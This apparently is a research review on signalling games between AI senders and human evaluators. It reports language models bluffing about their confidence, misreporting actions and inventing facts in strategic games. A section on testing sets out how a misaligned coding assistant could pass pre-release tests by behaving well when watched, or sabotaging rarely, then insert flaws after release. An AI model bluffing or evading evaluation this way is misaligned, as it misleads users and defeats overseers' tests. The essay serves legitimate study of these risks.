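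A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. In the simpler case, it bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves the user indifferent between trusting it again and not. She forgives only some failures, about 61% of them when δ is 0.25. Making the agent even more patient does not reduce its bluffing, but it does make the user forgive more often. Similarly, in the game with justifications, making bluffs easier changed the evaluator's acceptance rate but not the AI's bluffing rate.

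Trust is *exposed* if the user withdraws it after delegating on the basis of a high report, even when the task succeeds. When trust is exposed, the agent bluffs on every hard task if it values the current fee more than the next one. Otherwise, it bluffs on some of them.

The theory also allows equilibria in which a strategic agent hides that a task is easy by giving a low report, but only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

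### What the language model reported

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. They prompted it with the payoffs, the user's beliefs and the agent's true chance of success. They also told it that the agent was able and strategic, and that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. They calculated the user's responses with a formula, so the experiment has an AI sender and a solved equilibrium but no human evaluator.

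The researchers combined 25 pairs of beliefs with four values of δ and collected about 4,000 reports. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that the prompt said it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. The 56% covers all 100 situations, including 36 in which the user trusts the agent too little for any report to matter. The comparison with equilibrium rests on the other 64:

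| Hard tasks reported with high confidence | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust trust, model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Robust trust, equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile trust, model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile trust, equilibrium (average) | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

At a δ of 0.65, theory predicts 100% bluffing under both fragile and robust trust, and the model bluffed on about 72% of hard tasks. The close match under fragile trust at lower values of δ is misleading because the predicted 57% combines equilibrium rates from 14% to 93%, depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rates stay between 52% and 62%. The model bluffed more once δ passed the threshold, as theory predicts under fragile trust, but its bluffing rose at least as much under robust trust, where theory predicts no change. None of the situations fell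 in the exposed region, and the model under-reported too rarely to test that part of the theory.

If strategic agents bluffed on every hard task, the user should delegate after a high report in 64 of the 100 situations, but given how often this model bluffed, she should delegate in 82.

Arghal and colleagues trace the gap to the model's expectations about the user. The researchers prompted the model to estimate each report's payoff in this round and the next. When the two totals differed, the model chose the report with the higher total 95% of the time, so its choices were consistent with its estimates, but those estimates were too pessimistic. They implied a 68% chance of delegation after a high report in situations where delegation was certain. Under robust trust, where the next fee was also certain, the model estimated its expected value at 44% of the fee. With these next-round estimates,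 the theory's decision rule reproduced the unexpected rise in bluffing under robust trust.

The explanation is plausible, but the 95% figure is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The model wrote its expectations and its report in the same response, so the stated expectations may not have caused the choice of report. When another version of the prompt asked directly what the user would do, most of the payoff the model gave up came from not acting on its own prediction. The prompt's wording also changed the amount of bluffing, which averaged between 56% and 86% across five versions. The main results come from the version with the least bluffing.

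### Real questions

In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of success. Arghal and colleagues gave it multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once outside the game and once inside it, and each time asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
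| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| Extra confidence when right (percentage points) | 28.5 | 13.9 |
| Correct when confidence is 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence doubled in the game, mostly because its accuracy fell by about 6 points, which the researchers could not explain. Exaggeration accounts for less of the increase, since confidence rose by only about 3.5 points. The stronger evidence of strategic reporting is that the model's confidence reports became less informative. They differed only half as much between right and wrong answers as they did outside the game, and 56% of them were exactly 1.0. When the model's confidence in an answer was below 60% outside the game, it still reported 60% or more in the game about two-thirds of the time.

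An evaluator who had learned from the plain answers how much to trust a report of 90% would therefore trust the same figure too much in the game. Nobody received the reports in this experiment either, and it covered only one model and only the first round.

### What the bluffing costs a user

Arghal and colleagues also calculated how the measured reports would affect a user's payoff. To illustrate with a simplified single round, suppose a user has 100 tasks, half of them easy, and half the agents are honest. With only honest reports, she delegates the 50 easy tasks for a net 0.75 each and does the other 50 herself for 0.5 each. She earns 62.5, compared with 50 without an agent, so she gains 12.5 from delegating.

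If the strategic agents bluff on 56% of their 25 hard tasks, 14 hard tasks get high reports, and each brings her 0.05 instead of 0.5. She loses 6.3 in total, about half the gain. Knowing the bluffing rate doesn't help her, because she can't tell which 14 tasks are the bluffs. Tasks with a high report still succeed 70% of the time, which is above her threshold, so she should go on delegating them.

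Over both rounds and all the situations, a user who believes every report loses 68% of the gains from delegation. If she knew exactly how the agents report and how many of them are honest and able, she would keep about 52% of the gains instead of 32%, but 71% of the loss would remain. No user in this model could recover that remaining loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. A real user might recover some of it by checking the work, which the model does not allow.

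These figures describe hypothetical users and depend on some strong assumptions. The researchers measured only first-round reports and assumed that strategic agents always report high confidence in the second round, where about two thirds of the loss arises. They also applied the able agent's bluffing rate to less able agents, although in a smaller test the model bluffed less when cast as a less able agent. On the other hand, the prompt that produced the most damaging reports would raise the loss from 68% to 85%.

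Knowing how agents report can hurt a user who is wrong about which agents she faces. If every agent is strategic and more than about 73% of them are able, a user who takes reports at face value does better on average than one who knows the bluffing rate but underestimates the agents' ability. If fewer than 64% are able, the user who takes reports at face value would do better with no agent.

### Misreporting without instructions

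The prompt in the Confidence Game cast the model as a strategic player, so the results show how well it plays that role more than whether it would adopt the role unprompted. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested 18 models without instructing them to deceive. Each model chose between two actions, A and B, and wrote a message to the other player, who would choose next. They counted how often the message named the action the model had not chosen.

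Taylor and Bergen's main game was a version of Matching Pennies, in which one player gains at the other's expense, so a player gains by lying if the other believes the lie. For comparison, they set every payoff to zero, and in a separate test they had the other player choose before the message was sent. Lying gains nothing in either case. Eleven of the 18 models misreported significantly more in the main game than with zero payoffs, and eleven misreported significantly more when the message could still influence the other player than when it could not. Only four models misreported significantly less in a cooperative game than in the main game. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the effect of changing the payoffs remained significant in four models.

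The direction of the models' behavior matches the theory, but their lying rates mostly do not. In the equilibrium of a purely competitive game like this one, the message gives the other player no information. With two actions, that means the sender lies about half the time. The highest lying rate in the study was roughly 50%, and other models lied less. Excluding messages that named no action, a receiver would have done better by believing those models than by following the equilibrium strategy of ignoring them.

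Models with higher scores on separate reasoning tests tended to adjust their misreporting more to the incentives, though not in every comparison. Reasoning versions of two models also misreported more in the competitive game than their ordinary counterparts. Newer models may therefore come closer to the predicted behaviour than these 18, which are all more than a year old. But the evidence is only a correlation, and the reasoning versions differ from the others in more than reasoning ability. A reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced misreporting in eight models. Taylor and Bergen measured only the senders' behaviour, had no human play the receiver, and did not compare the models' rates with a solved equilibrium.

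### When the receiver can check

Checking should change what a sender says, and there is evidence that it does for language models. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had five models play both sender and receiver in job applications, insurance claims and used-car sales. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts and decided what to claim about them. The receiver could check only some of the facts, which reduced its payoff, and then estimated all of them. The sender was penalized if a check contradicted a claim.

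The researchers then varied the rules for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When claims were free and impossible to check, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver could see the truth of anything the sender disclosed, the sender largely stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. Theory predicts the direction of both changes.

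The receiver's response fits the theory less well. In the classic theory of disclosure, a receiver should be most suspicious of silence when the sender could easily have proved a good fact. The receiver in this study instead became more pessimistic about missing facts as claims became harder to verify. This is not a clean test of the theory, because a sender may stay silent when making a claim is costly, but it suggests that an AI receiver may not have the scepticism that full disclosure depends on.

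The senders also differed widely. GPT-4.1 mini left out a great deal but didn't invent or exaggerate anything, while Grok omitted, invented and exaggerated. An evaluator who knows only that the sender is an AI therefore can't infer how often it bluffs.

None of the receivers was human. Mahmud and colleagues consider an analytical equilibrium impractical because the sender can write anything, so they used average tournament payoffs to find which model each side would choose. With 12 facts, the tournament had one stable pair, Kimi K2 Thinking as the sender and Gemini 3 Flash as the receiver. With 24 facts it had none, because in every pair at least one side could gain by switching models. This kind of stability applies only to the choice among five existing models and does not show that any of them chose its words optimally.

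### Learning to talk

Simple learning algorithms come much closer to equilibrium than these language models do. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated the Crawford–Sobel game, in which the sender wants a somewhat higher response than the receiver does. The sender sees one of six values between 0 and 1 and picks one of six messages that have no meaning at the start. The receiver sees the message and picks a number. For each situation and each possible choice, both programs keep an estimate of the payoff, which they update after every play:

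new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (payoff − old estimate).

The two programs usually make the choice with the highest estimate, and they try other choices less often over time. Neither is programmed with any game theory, and the estimates are its only record of earlier rounds.

The programs' play settled down in all 1,000 runs at each level of conflict between the two sides, usually within a million rounds and mostly at an equilibrium. The messages became less informative as the conflict grew. Over a middle range of conflict, the programs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. They deviated most from exact equilibrium near the levels of conflict where full honesty stops being possible and where babbling becomes the only equilibrium, but even there they lost very little by deviating.

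The simulation has artificial senders and a known set of equilibria, but again no human evaluators. Its result also depends on a receiver that keeps learning until it responds optimally. Condorelli and Furlan note that people playing this game typically communicate more than the most informative equilibrium allows, a pattern these simple learners do not reproduce. Human raters may respond less than optimally, so training a language model on their ratings may not lead to an equilibrium.

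### Why tests can mislead

An evaluator who can't rely on equilibrium predictions needs to measure how often the AI bluffs. But Kovařík and colleagues argue that a strategic system may behave differently when someone is measuring it, and that tests should account for this. They illustrate the problem with a company that thinks a coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned. The company tests the assistant 1,000 times, releases it only if it never inserts a security flaw, and then uses it 10,000 times.

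Suppose a misaligned assistant sabotages 1% of its tasks, in tests and real use alike. It would almost never pass 1,000 tests, so a clean record lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it can tell a test from real use, it will behave well in every test and insert flaws after release. In that case the company learns nothing from a clean record, and the probability stays at 50%.

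Testing still helps if the assistant can't tell testing from release. A misaligned assistant that gains only from sabotage after release does best to sabotage about one task in 1,000, because sabotaging more often would make it too likely to be caught. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing the test and, if it passes, inserts about ten flaws after release. By Bayes' rule, a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment only to about 27%, far above 1 in 20,000.

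If real use often contains clues that never appear in tests, a misaligned assistant can behave well until it sees one, and running more tests will never catch it. The assistant may also cause harm that the company can't recognise as sabotage.

These models are deliberately simple, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating the results as facts about real systems. They also discuss the objection that developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or to detect scheming by examining an AI system's internal workings. They reply that both claims are speculation about how future methods will work on future systems, and that research is the way to settle them.

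A system can defeat a test without deliberating. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wanted to eliminate digital organisms that replicated quickly, so they measured replication rates in special test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else. Language models get a much plainer cue in the Confidence Game and in Taylor and Bergen's study, where the prompts openly describe a game with points or payoffs. The bluffing rates measured there may therefore not hold in ordinary use.

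## How can an evaluator's response be compared with the prediction?

An experimenter who needs to know exactly how often the sender bluffs can replace the AI with a script. In the game with costly justifications, the script might justify every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The experimenter must still choose among four standards for judging the evaluator's decisions.

In equilibrium, the evaluator accepts 60% of justified answers. Her best response to actual play is whatever earns her the most against this script. Her best response to her stated beliefs is whatever would earn her the most if the probabilities she reports were right. A literal reader believes every signal and so accepts every justified answer.

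Suppose one script bluffs on 20% of wrong answers and another on 80%. After a justification, the chance that the answer is correct is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83 with the first script, and

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56 with the second.

Her threshold is 2/3, so she should accept in the first case and reject in the second.

| Justified answers she accepts | Script bluffs on 20% | Script bluffs on 80% |
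|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 60% | 60% |
| Best response to actual play | 100% | 0% |
| Best response to stated beliefs | 100% if she puts the chance above 2/3, 0% if below | the same rule |
| Literal reader | 100% | 100% |

Equilibrium is the wrong benchmark for an evaluator facing a scripted sender, because the script bluffs at the same rate whatever she does, so her rejections can't deter bluffing as they do in equilibrium. A script that bluffed on exactly half of the wrong answers would copy the equilibrium sender, but it would be useless as a test because the evaluator would earn the same at every acceptance rate.

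An evaluator's stated beliefs help show whether her mistake lies in her belief or her choice. Suppose she accepts a justified answer from the 80% script. If she puts its chance of being correct at 75%, her choice follows from her belief, but the belief is wrong. If she says 55%, her belief is about right and the choice is the mistake, unless she reported her belief carelessly or likes taking risks.

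### Why the design needs two scripts

The difference between an evaluator's acceptance rates under the 20% and 80% scripts is more informative than either rate alone. Under the 20% script, a skilled strategist looks the same as a literal reader, since both accept everything, and under the 80% script the strategist looks the same as someone who distrusts all AI. The difference between the two rates is 100 percentage points for the best response and zero for a literal reader, a blanket sceptic or someone playing the equilibrium.

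An evaluator who accepts 80% of justified answers in both conditions has not responded to the sender's strategy, although her acceptance rate may look like moderate trust. Over 100 answers from each script, she gains 24 with the first and loses 24 with the second, for a total of zero. Any other constant acceptance rate would give the same total. The best response earns 30 with the first script and loses nothing with the second.

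This is a mistake only if she could have known which script she faced. If she thinks the two scripts are equally likely and has no other information, she puts the chance that a justified answer is correct at exactly 2/3, so every acceptance rate is equally good for her.

The experimenter can therefore vary what the evaluator knows. If she is told that 83% of justified answers are correct, she only has to make the decision. If she is told the bluffing rate instead, she must also apply Bayes' rule, and if she learns only from experience, she must estimate the rate as well. An evaluator who responds correctly when told the 83% but not when told the bluffing rate has trouble with inference rather than with the decision. Even if nobody tells her which answers were correct, she can learn something from how often answers are justified, because the first script justifies 60% of its answers and the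 second 90%.

### Payment, beliefs and feedback

The threshold of 2/3 applies only if the evaluator cares about the payoffs in the model. Experimental economists try to ensure this by paying participants according to those payoffs, a method called induced value. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the textbook principles of the field, along with avoiding deception and limiting cues about what the experimenter hopes to see. Even with such payments, a cautious person may reject an answer with an 83% chance of being correct because she dislikes the risk of a loss. Experimenters can reduce this problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize.

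Payment can also give participants a reason to report their beliefs honestly. One such scheme, a proper scoring rule, pays a participant who reports probability r that an answer is correct 1 − (1 − r)² if it is correct and 1 − r² if it is wrong. Someone who believes the chance is 55% expects to earn about 0.75 by reporting 55%, but only 0.63 by reporting 90%. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) combined both kinds of payment in a fact-checking experiment. Participants earned 35 cents for each statement they classified correctly and could win another $20 in a lottery, with better odds the more accurate their stated probabilities were.

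In the strategy method, each participant says in advance what she would do after every possible signal, and the experimenter then carries out her choice for the signal that is actually sent. This reveals her response even to signals that are rarely or never sent. For example, in the equilibrium where the AI never justifies its answers, the strategy method can show whether evaluators would accept an unexpected justification, as condition D1 requires. However, people may be calmer when planning a response than when reacting to a signal they have just received.

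Using computerised senders removes another uncertainty, because participants do not have to guess the sender's motives. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026), 307 people guessed the colour of a ball with advice from simple programs. Each program was equally likely to be perfect or no better than a coin toss, and participants knew that it had no strategy. When seven of the ten balls were green, advice of "green" should have raised the probability that the program was perfect from 50% to 58%, and advice of "blue" should have lowered it to 38%. About half of the participants did not change their view of the program at all, and demand for further advice did not depend on which colour the program had named.

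Yet they did use the advice when guessing, and rightly followed "green" more often than "blue". The study compares human evaluators with a calculated rational benchmark, but its adviser was not strategic, so poor strategic reasoning can't explain the evaluators' failure to judge the adviser. Weak incentives may partly explain it, because Bregolin and colleagues did not pay for accurate beliefs, and a piece of advice cost only 5 points when a correct guess earned 500.

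If evaluators fail to respond to a script, they may not know its bluffing rate or may not care enough to work it out. To tell these apart, an experimenter can give some participants feedback, some payment, some both and some neither. The feedback should cover rejected answers too, because otherwise an evaluator who starts out suspicious rejects everything and never discovers that she was wrong.

### Leniency and discrimination

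A high false-positive rate may mean that an evaluator can't tell right answers from wrong ones, or that she can but accepts too readily. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. Its measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose one evaluator accepts 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, while another accepts 50% and 16%. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they discriminate equally well, and the first is simply more lenient. With the payoffs of the running example, leniency costs her dearly. She loses 8 per 100 answers, while the stricter evaluator gains 9.

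Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, draw a similar distinction in terms of payoffs. Researchers often define appropriate reliance on AI as accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this definition mixes up different errors. An evaluator who accepts everything from the 20% script will accept some wrong answers even though she is making the best decision available to her.

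Their method can be adapted to the two scripts. Suppose an evaluator sees 60 justified answers from the 20% script and 90 from the 80% script, and knows which script produced each. Her best policy is to accept the 60 and reject the 90, which earns 30. If she accepts 80% of each group, she accepts 120 answers and earns nothing. An ideal evaluator who had to accept 120 would take all 60 from the 20% script and 60 from the 80% script, and would earn 10. The evaluator therefore loses 20 by accepting too many answers and another 10 by choosing the wrong ones. If she had accepted 40% of each group, she would have accepted the right number, and the whole loss of 30 would have come from failing to distinguish between the groups.

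Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments on AI advice and found sources of loss that the original interpretations had not accounted for. The human evaluators in those experiments can be compared with a rational benchmark, but the AI has no stake in whether they accept its recommendations.

### Estimating how people reason

An average acceptance rate can match equilibrium even if nobody plays the equilibrium strategy. The level-k model sorts people by how many steps ahead they think. In the running example, the simplest evaluator takes justifications literally and accepts every justified answer. A sender who thinks one step ahead of this evaluator bluffs on every wrong answer, because a bluff costs 0.6 and acceptance is worth 1. An evaluator one step ahead of that sender learns nothing from a justification, so she rejects. If 60% of evaluators are of the first type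 and 40% are of the second, they accept 60% of justified answers, which is the equilibrium rate.

The experimenter can tell the theories apart by cutting the cost of a bluff to 0.3. The acceptance rate predicted by equilibrium then falls to 30%, but the mixture of types still predicts 60%, since neither type has a reason to change. Structural estimation uses such differences to find the mix of types that best fits people's choices across several games.

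A related method estimates how people revise their beliefs. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe a common model by the economist David Grether, which for two possibilities comes to

new odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

With α and β both equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule. She reacts too little to evidence if β is below 1 and too much if it is above 1. In the running example, the prior odds are 1, so α has no effect, and testing whether she neglects prior odds would require a different starting probability. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a justification accompanies a correct answer divided by the probability that it accompanies a wrong one. It is 5 for the first script and 1.25 for the second.

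Accepting requires odds above 2, so an evaluator with a β below 0.43 would reject even the answers from the 20% script. To accept those from the 80% script, she would need a β above 3.1, which would be an extreme overreaction. By comparison, when Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of this model, people's weight on an AI's stated probability was 0.8. So if an evaluator knows how often the 80% script bluffs and still accepts its answers, she is more likely to have ignored the bluffing rate altogether than to have made an ordinary error in weighing evidence.

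### What people do with an honest AI

Agarwal and colleagues measured how people respond when an AI has no reason to bluff. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and could search the web. They also saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted so that, for example, 80% of the statements marked "80%" were true.

The researchers summarised behaviour in a curve, V(x), which gives people's accuracy when the AI reports probability x. They call it a sufficient statistic because a designer who knows the curve needs no further theory of how people think. This assumes that accuracy varies only with x. For example, a report of 70% must have the same effect as a report that the AI's figure is equally likely to be 50% or 90%.

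In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI's probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they added knowledge of their own. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy the AI. These results implied that the AI should decide the cases where it was confident alone, and that people should decide the rest after seeing its probability.

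A second experiment tested five designs on new participants, and the curve from the first stage predicted the accuracy of each to within 1.6 percentage points. The recommended design was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% for people who saw the AI's probability and made every decision. The prediction was furthest off for people without AI help, who did better than predicted, probably because the AI tended to be confident about statements that people also found easy.

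Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how people combined the AI's figure with their own impressions. People's main error was overconfidence in those impressions. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they put on the AI's figure would have added only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern. The researchers assumed that everyone combined the two using the same rule, and they did not preregister this analysis.

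The experiment has an AI system, human evaluators and a rational benchmark, but it does not test strategic reasoning, because the AI's figure is honest and a literal reader interprets it correctly. The experiment is more useful as a control, since people who underuse an honest 83% may also reject too many answers from the 20% script, even if they understand the script perfectly.

### Difficulties with AI senders

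Game theory treats messages as labels, so an evaluator can check how often a given message accompanied correct answers, but a language model may never write the same justification twice. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, faced this problem when they moved between two persuasion games. In the first, a travel agent chose one of seven existing hotel reviews to show a customer, and the researchers could describe each review with a fixed list of features. In the second, sellers wrote their own messages, so the list no longer applied and the researchers used a model that processes text directly. Such a model helps to predict decisions, but it does not supply the fixed set of messages that an equilibrium calculation needs. An experimenter can sort free text into categories, but the result depends on the categories chosen.

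The sender's type is also hard to observe. To measure GPT-4o's knowledge, Agarwal and colleagues used the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word. By this measure, it classified 73.3% of statements correctly. When they asked it to state a probability instead, its accuracy fell to 67.5%. Next-word probabilities are hard to obtain from newer reasoning models, so researchers have to rely on stated ones, which are often rounded. Stated probabilities are also messages, so a strategic sender could choose them for their effect.

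Models also change faster than researchers can run experiments with people. In a 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues combined their curve from 2024 with the probabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol. With web search, the newer model was right 86.4% of the time on its own. The curve predicted that people who saw its probabilities and made every decision themselves would be right 83.0% of the time. No participant saw GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, so the prediction assumes that people would treat its "90%" as they treated GPT-4o's.

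Participants also bring their own beliefs about AI. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports on a game in which players try to guess a set fraction of the average guess and the equilibrium choice is zero. People, especially strong strategic reasoners, chose zero more often against language models than against other people. Of the 11 who chose zero against the models, six cited the models' reasoning ability and four expected cooperation. These numbers are small, but the two expectations could have opposite effects in a signalling game. An evaluator who expects a calculating sender should be suspicious, while one who expects a cooperative sender may believe whatever it says. An experimenter can check for such effects by attributing the same justifications to an AI, a person or a plain computer program, as long as the attributions are true.

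### The dispute over deception

Experimental economists and psychologists differ on whether researchers may deceive participants. Economists generally do not, and many of their journals will not publish studies that do. They argue that payment works only if participants believe the instructions, and that each deceptive study makes later studies harder to run. Psychologists are more permissive. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception if the value of the research justifies it, no effective alternative is feasible and participants learn the truth afterwards. It prohibits deception about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe distress.

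The economists' argument is especially strong when a study is about suspicion. If participants doubt that the sender is an AI with a stake in approval, their distrust of the experimenter will look like scepticism about the sender's signals. Psychologists can reply that complete honesty changes what the study measures. A participant who is told that a script justifies 80% of its wrong answers faces a probability exercise, while ordinary users of AI get no such warning.

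Some designs avoid the choice. The instructions can truthfully say that a program justifies some of its wrong answers but omit the rate, because many economists distinguish withholding information from lying. Alternatively, participants can judge answers that a language model actually wrote under instructions to win approval. The experimenter then cannot set the bluffing rate exactly but can still measure it.

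### Can language models stand in for human evaluators?

Simulated participants would be cheap and raise fewer ethical problems. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues tested their use in the hotel game. Their data contain 71,579 decisions by 210 people, who each faced six scripted travel agents and could learn from earlier rounds. Five language models then played the customer, and the researchers trained prediction programs on the simulated decisions.

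The main program predicted real people's decisions better after training on 512 or more simulated players from the best model, Qwen-2-72B, than after training on 110 real people. With 4,096 simulated players, it was right 79.1% of the time, compared with about 58% for always predicting the more common decision. But training on data from the other four models never gave better predictions than training on the 110 people. Accuracy was about 77% when the simulated customers reacted only to how favourable the review sounded, and only 2 or 3 points higher when they could also react to the agent's past conduct.

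Predicting single decisions, as the study does, differs from measuring a response to the sender's strategy. For the evaluator who accepts 80% in both conditions, a program that always predicted "accept" would be right 80% of the time but would put her acceptance rate at 100%. The relevant property is calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, and programs trained only on simulated data were worse calibrated than those trained on people. After the researchers had tuned a model on the 110 people, adding the same people's decisions to the simulated ones cut its average calibration error from 0.15 to 0.08. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues tested only persuasion games, using scripts for the main results that were also used in training, and they could not say when the method would fail.

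Other studies also give reasons for caution. Cheng and colleagues had language models play the court in persuasion games based on old London trials. Without special instructions, the larger models were roughly Bayesian, unlike many people. They could also follow a biased updating rule if the prompt specified one, but then the experimenter is assuming the bias rather than discovering it. Wang and colleagues tested four models on economic games and found that, in about half of the games, asking multiple-choice instead of open-ended questions significantly changed the choices of all four.

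In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason different numbers of steps ahead and chose the mixture of copies that best fitted earlier human data. In 1,500 new games with 4,500 people, the mixture gave the actions people took 1.38 times as much probability as equilibrium did, on average. Manning and Horton stress that a prompt can match one set of data by accident, so it must be tested in games that differ from those used to choose it. None of the games tested how people judge a sender's signals, so the result can't show whether such agents would accept too many justified answers or too few.

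## How far do people depart from equilibrium when the sender is human?

Economists have paid volunteers to play signalling games against one another since the 1980s. The equilibrium of these games has been solved, but the senders and evaluators are both human, typically students. When the experimenter changes the incentives, behaviour mostly moves in the direction that theory predicts, though the size of the change is harder to predict. On the whole, people are more trusting than equilibrium predicts, both when a sender makes a claim and when a sender withholds information.

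### Cheap talk

The usual test is the Crawford–Sobel game, in which the sender wants a somewhat higher response than is best for the receiver. Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji ran the first such test in 1995 and found that messages carried more information when the two sides' interests were closer, as theory predicts.

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, gave the hidden number five possible values and let the sender choose among five matching messages. The messages revealed more about the number, and receivers relied on them more, than the most informative equilibrium allows. Yet both sides earned very nearly what that equilibrium predicts, so the departure could not have been detected from payoffs alone.

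Human senders usually reveal more than equilibrium predicts because they exaggerate crudely. In equilibrium the sender reports only a range, but people tend to name a number somewhat above the true one. If they always added the same amount, a receiver could subtract it and recover the true number exactly. This can't be an equilibrium because the sender would then do better by adding more.

Part of the overcommunication may reflect how hard the game is. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) had the same Taiwanese subjects play a version with five possible states and one with three. Hsieh and Wang again found overcommunication, but play was closer to equilibrium in the three-state version.

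*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) used an accept-or-reject decision, as in the running example. The sender holds two numbers from 1 to 9, claims what they are, and always wants the receiver to accept. The receiver should accept only if the numbers add up to at least 9, as they do in 53 of the 81 combinations. In equilibrium she learns nothing from the claim, so she always accepts and is right 65% of the time.

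Most senders claimed to have good numbers, but some with bad numbers admitted it. A receiver could therefore beat the equilibrium payoff by rejecting the senders who confessed and accepting everyone else. Receivers didn't do this consistently, so they lost some of the benefit of the senders' honesty and earned about as much as in equilibrium. As in Cai and Wang's experiment, earnings were close to equilibrium even though people didn't play the equilibrium strategies.

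### Prose instead of numbers

Most of these games restrict the sender to a number or a fixed label, but an AI system mostly writes prose. The restriction might itself cause overcommunication, because someone who has to name a number can't easily be vague. Minozzi and Woon (2025) tested this in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* with 74 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh.

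The sender saw a target between −100 and 100, and the receiver tried to match it. The sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 80 above the target in the first 15 rounds and 40 above it in the next 15. In three sessions senders picked a number on a slider, and in the other three they typed whatever they liked. Players kept the same role throughout but had a randomly chosen partner each round.

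With a gap of 80, babbling is the only equilibrium, so the receiver should always choose 0. With a gap of 40, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender credibly reports whether the target is below −80, and the receiver chooses −90 if it is and 10 if it isn't. If everyone played the more informative equilibrium whenever there was one, the correlation between target and choice over all 30 rounds would be about 0.37.

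| | Equilibrium | Numbers | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between target and receiver's choice | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Average distance between them | 46 | 43.6 | 39.0 |

Prose therefore increased overcommunication, contrary to what Minozzi and Woon had expected. Receivers' choices were also further from the equilibrium choices with prose than with numbers, significantly so when the gap was 80. The predicted effect of incentives survived. With the smaller gap, receivers came about 13 points closer to the target when senders used numbers and about 17 points closer when they used prose. (Everyone played the smaller gap second, so practice may account for some of this.)

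The benefits of prose went mainly to senders. When the gap was 80, they earned about $1.16 more with prose than with numbers, on a base of roughly $12, while receivers' gain of $0.14 was indistinguishable from zero. Prose also raised, from about 45% to 62%, the share of receivers' choices that fell between the two players' ideals, where neither player can gain without the other losing.

So free text helped senders most in the condition where theory predicts that talk achieves nothing. The experiment had only three sessions of each kind, and its senders were students typing short messages to other students. We can't infer from it how receivers would respond to a fluent page from a language model. But it doesn't support the idea that people become more guarded, or closer to equilibrium, once a sender can write freely.

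### Silence and partial evidence

When senders can prove what they claim, behaviour departs from equilibrium in the opposite direction. Theory predicts that senders will disclose all but the worst information, because receivers will assume the worst if they stay silent, but senders in experiments usually disclose less than that. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders could either disclose private information truthfully or withhold it. They disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable.

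Jin and colleagues also asked senders and receivers about their beliefs. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs, so their silence was a reasonable response to the receivers they faced. Receivers' choices also followed from their own beliefs, but many of those beliefs were too favourable to silent senders, so their errors came more from what they inferred from silence than from how they acted on it.

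Burdea and colleagues studied what happens when only part of a claim can be verified. In one of their two treatments with evidence, the sender chose which of the two numbers to reveal. In the other, the receiver heard the claim and then chose which number to check.

When the sum must reach 11, only 44% of combinations qualify, so a receiver who knows nothing rejects everyone and is right 56% of the time. In the best equilibrium with evidence, she accepts whenever at least one number is 7 or more. She therefore accepts 33 of the 36 good combinations and 12 of the 45 bad ones, which raises her accuracy to 81%.

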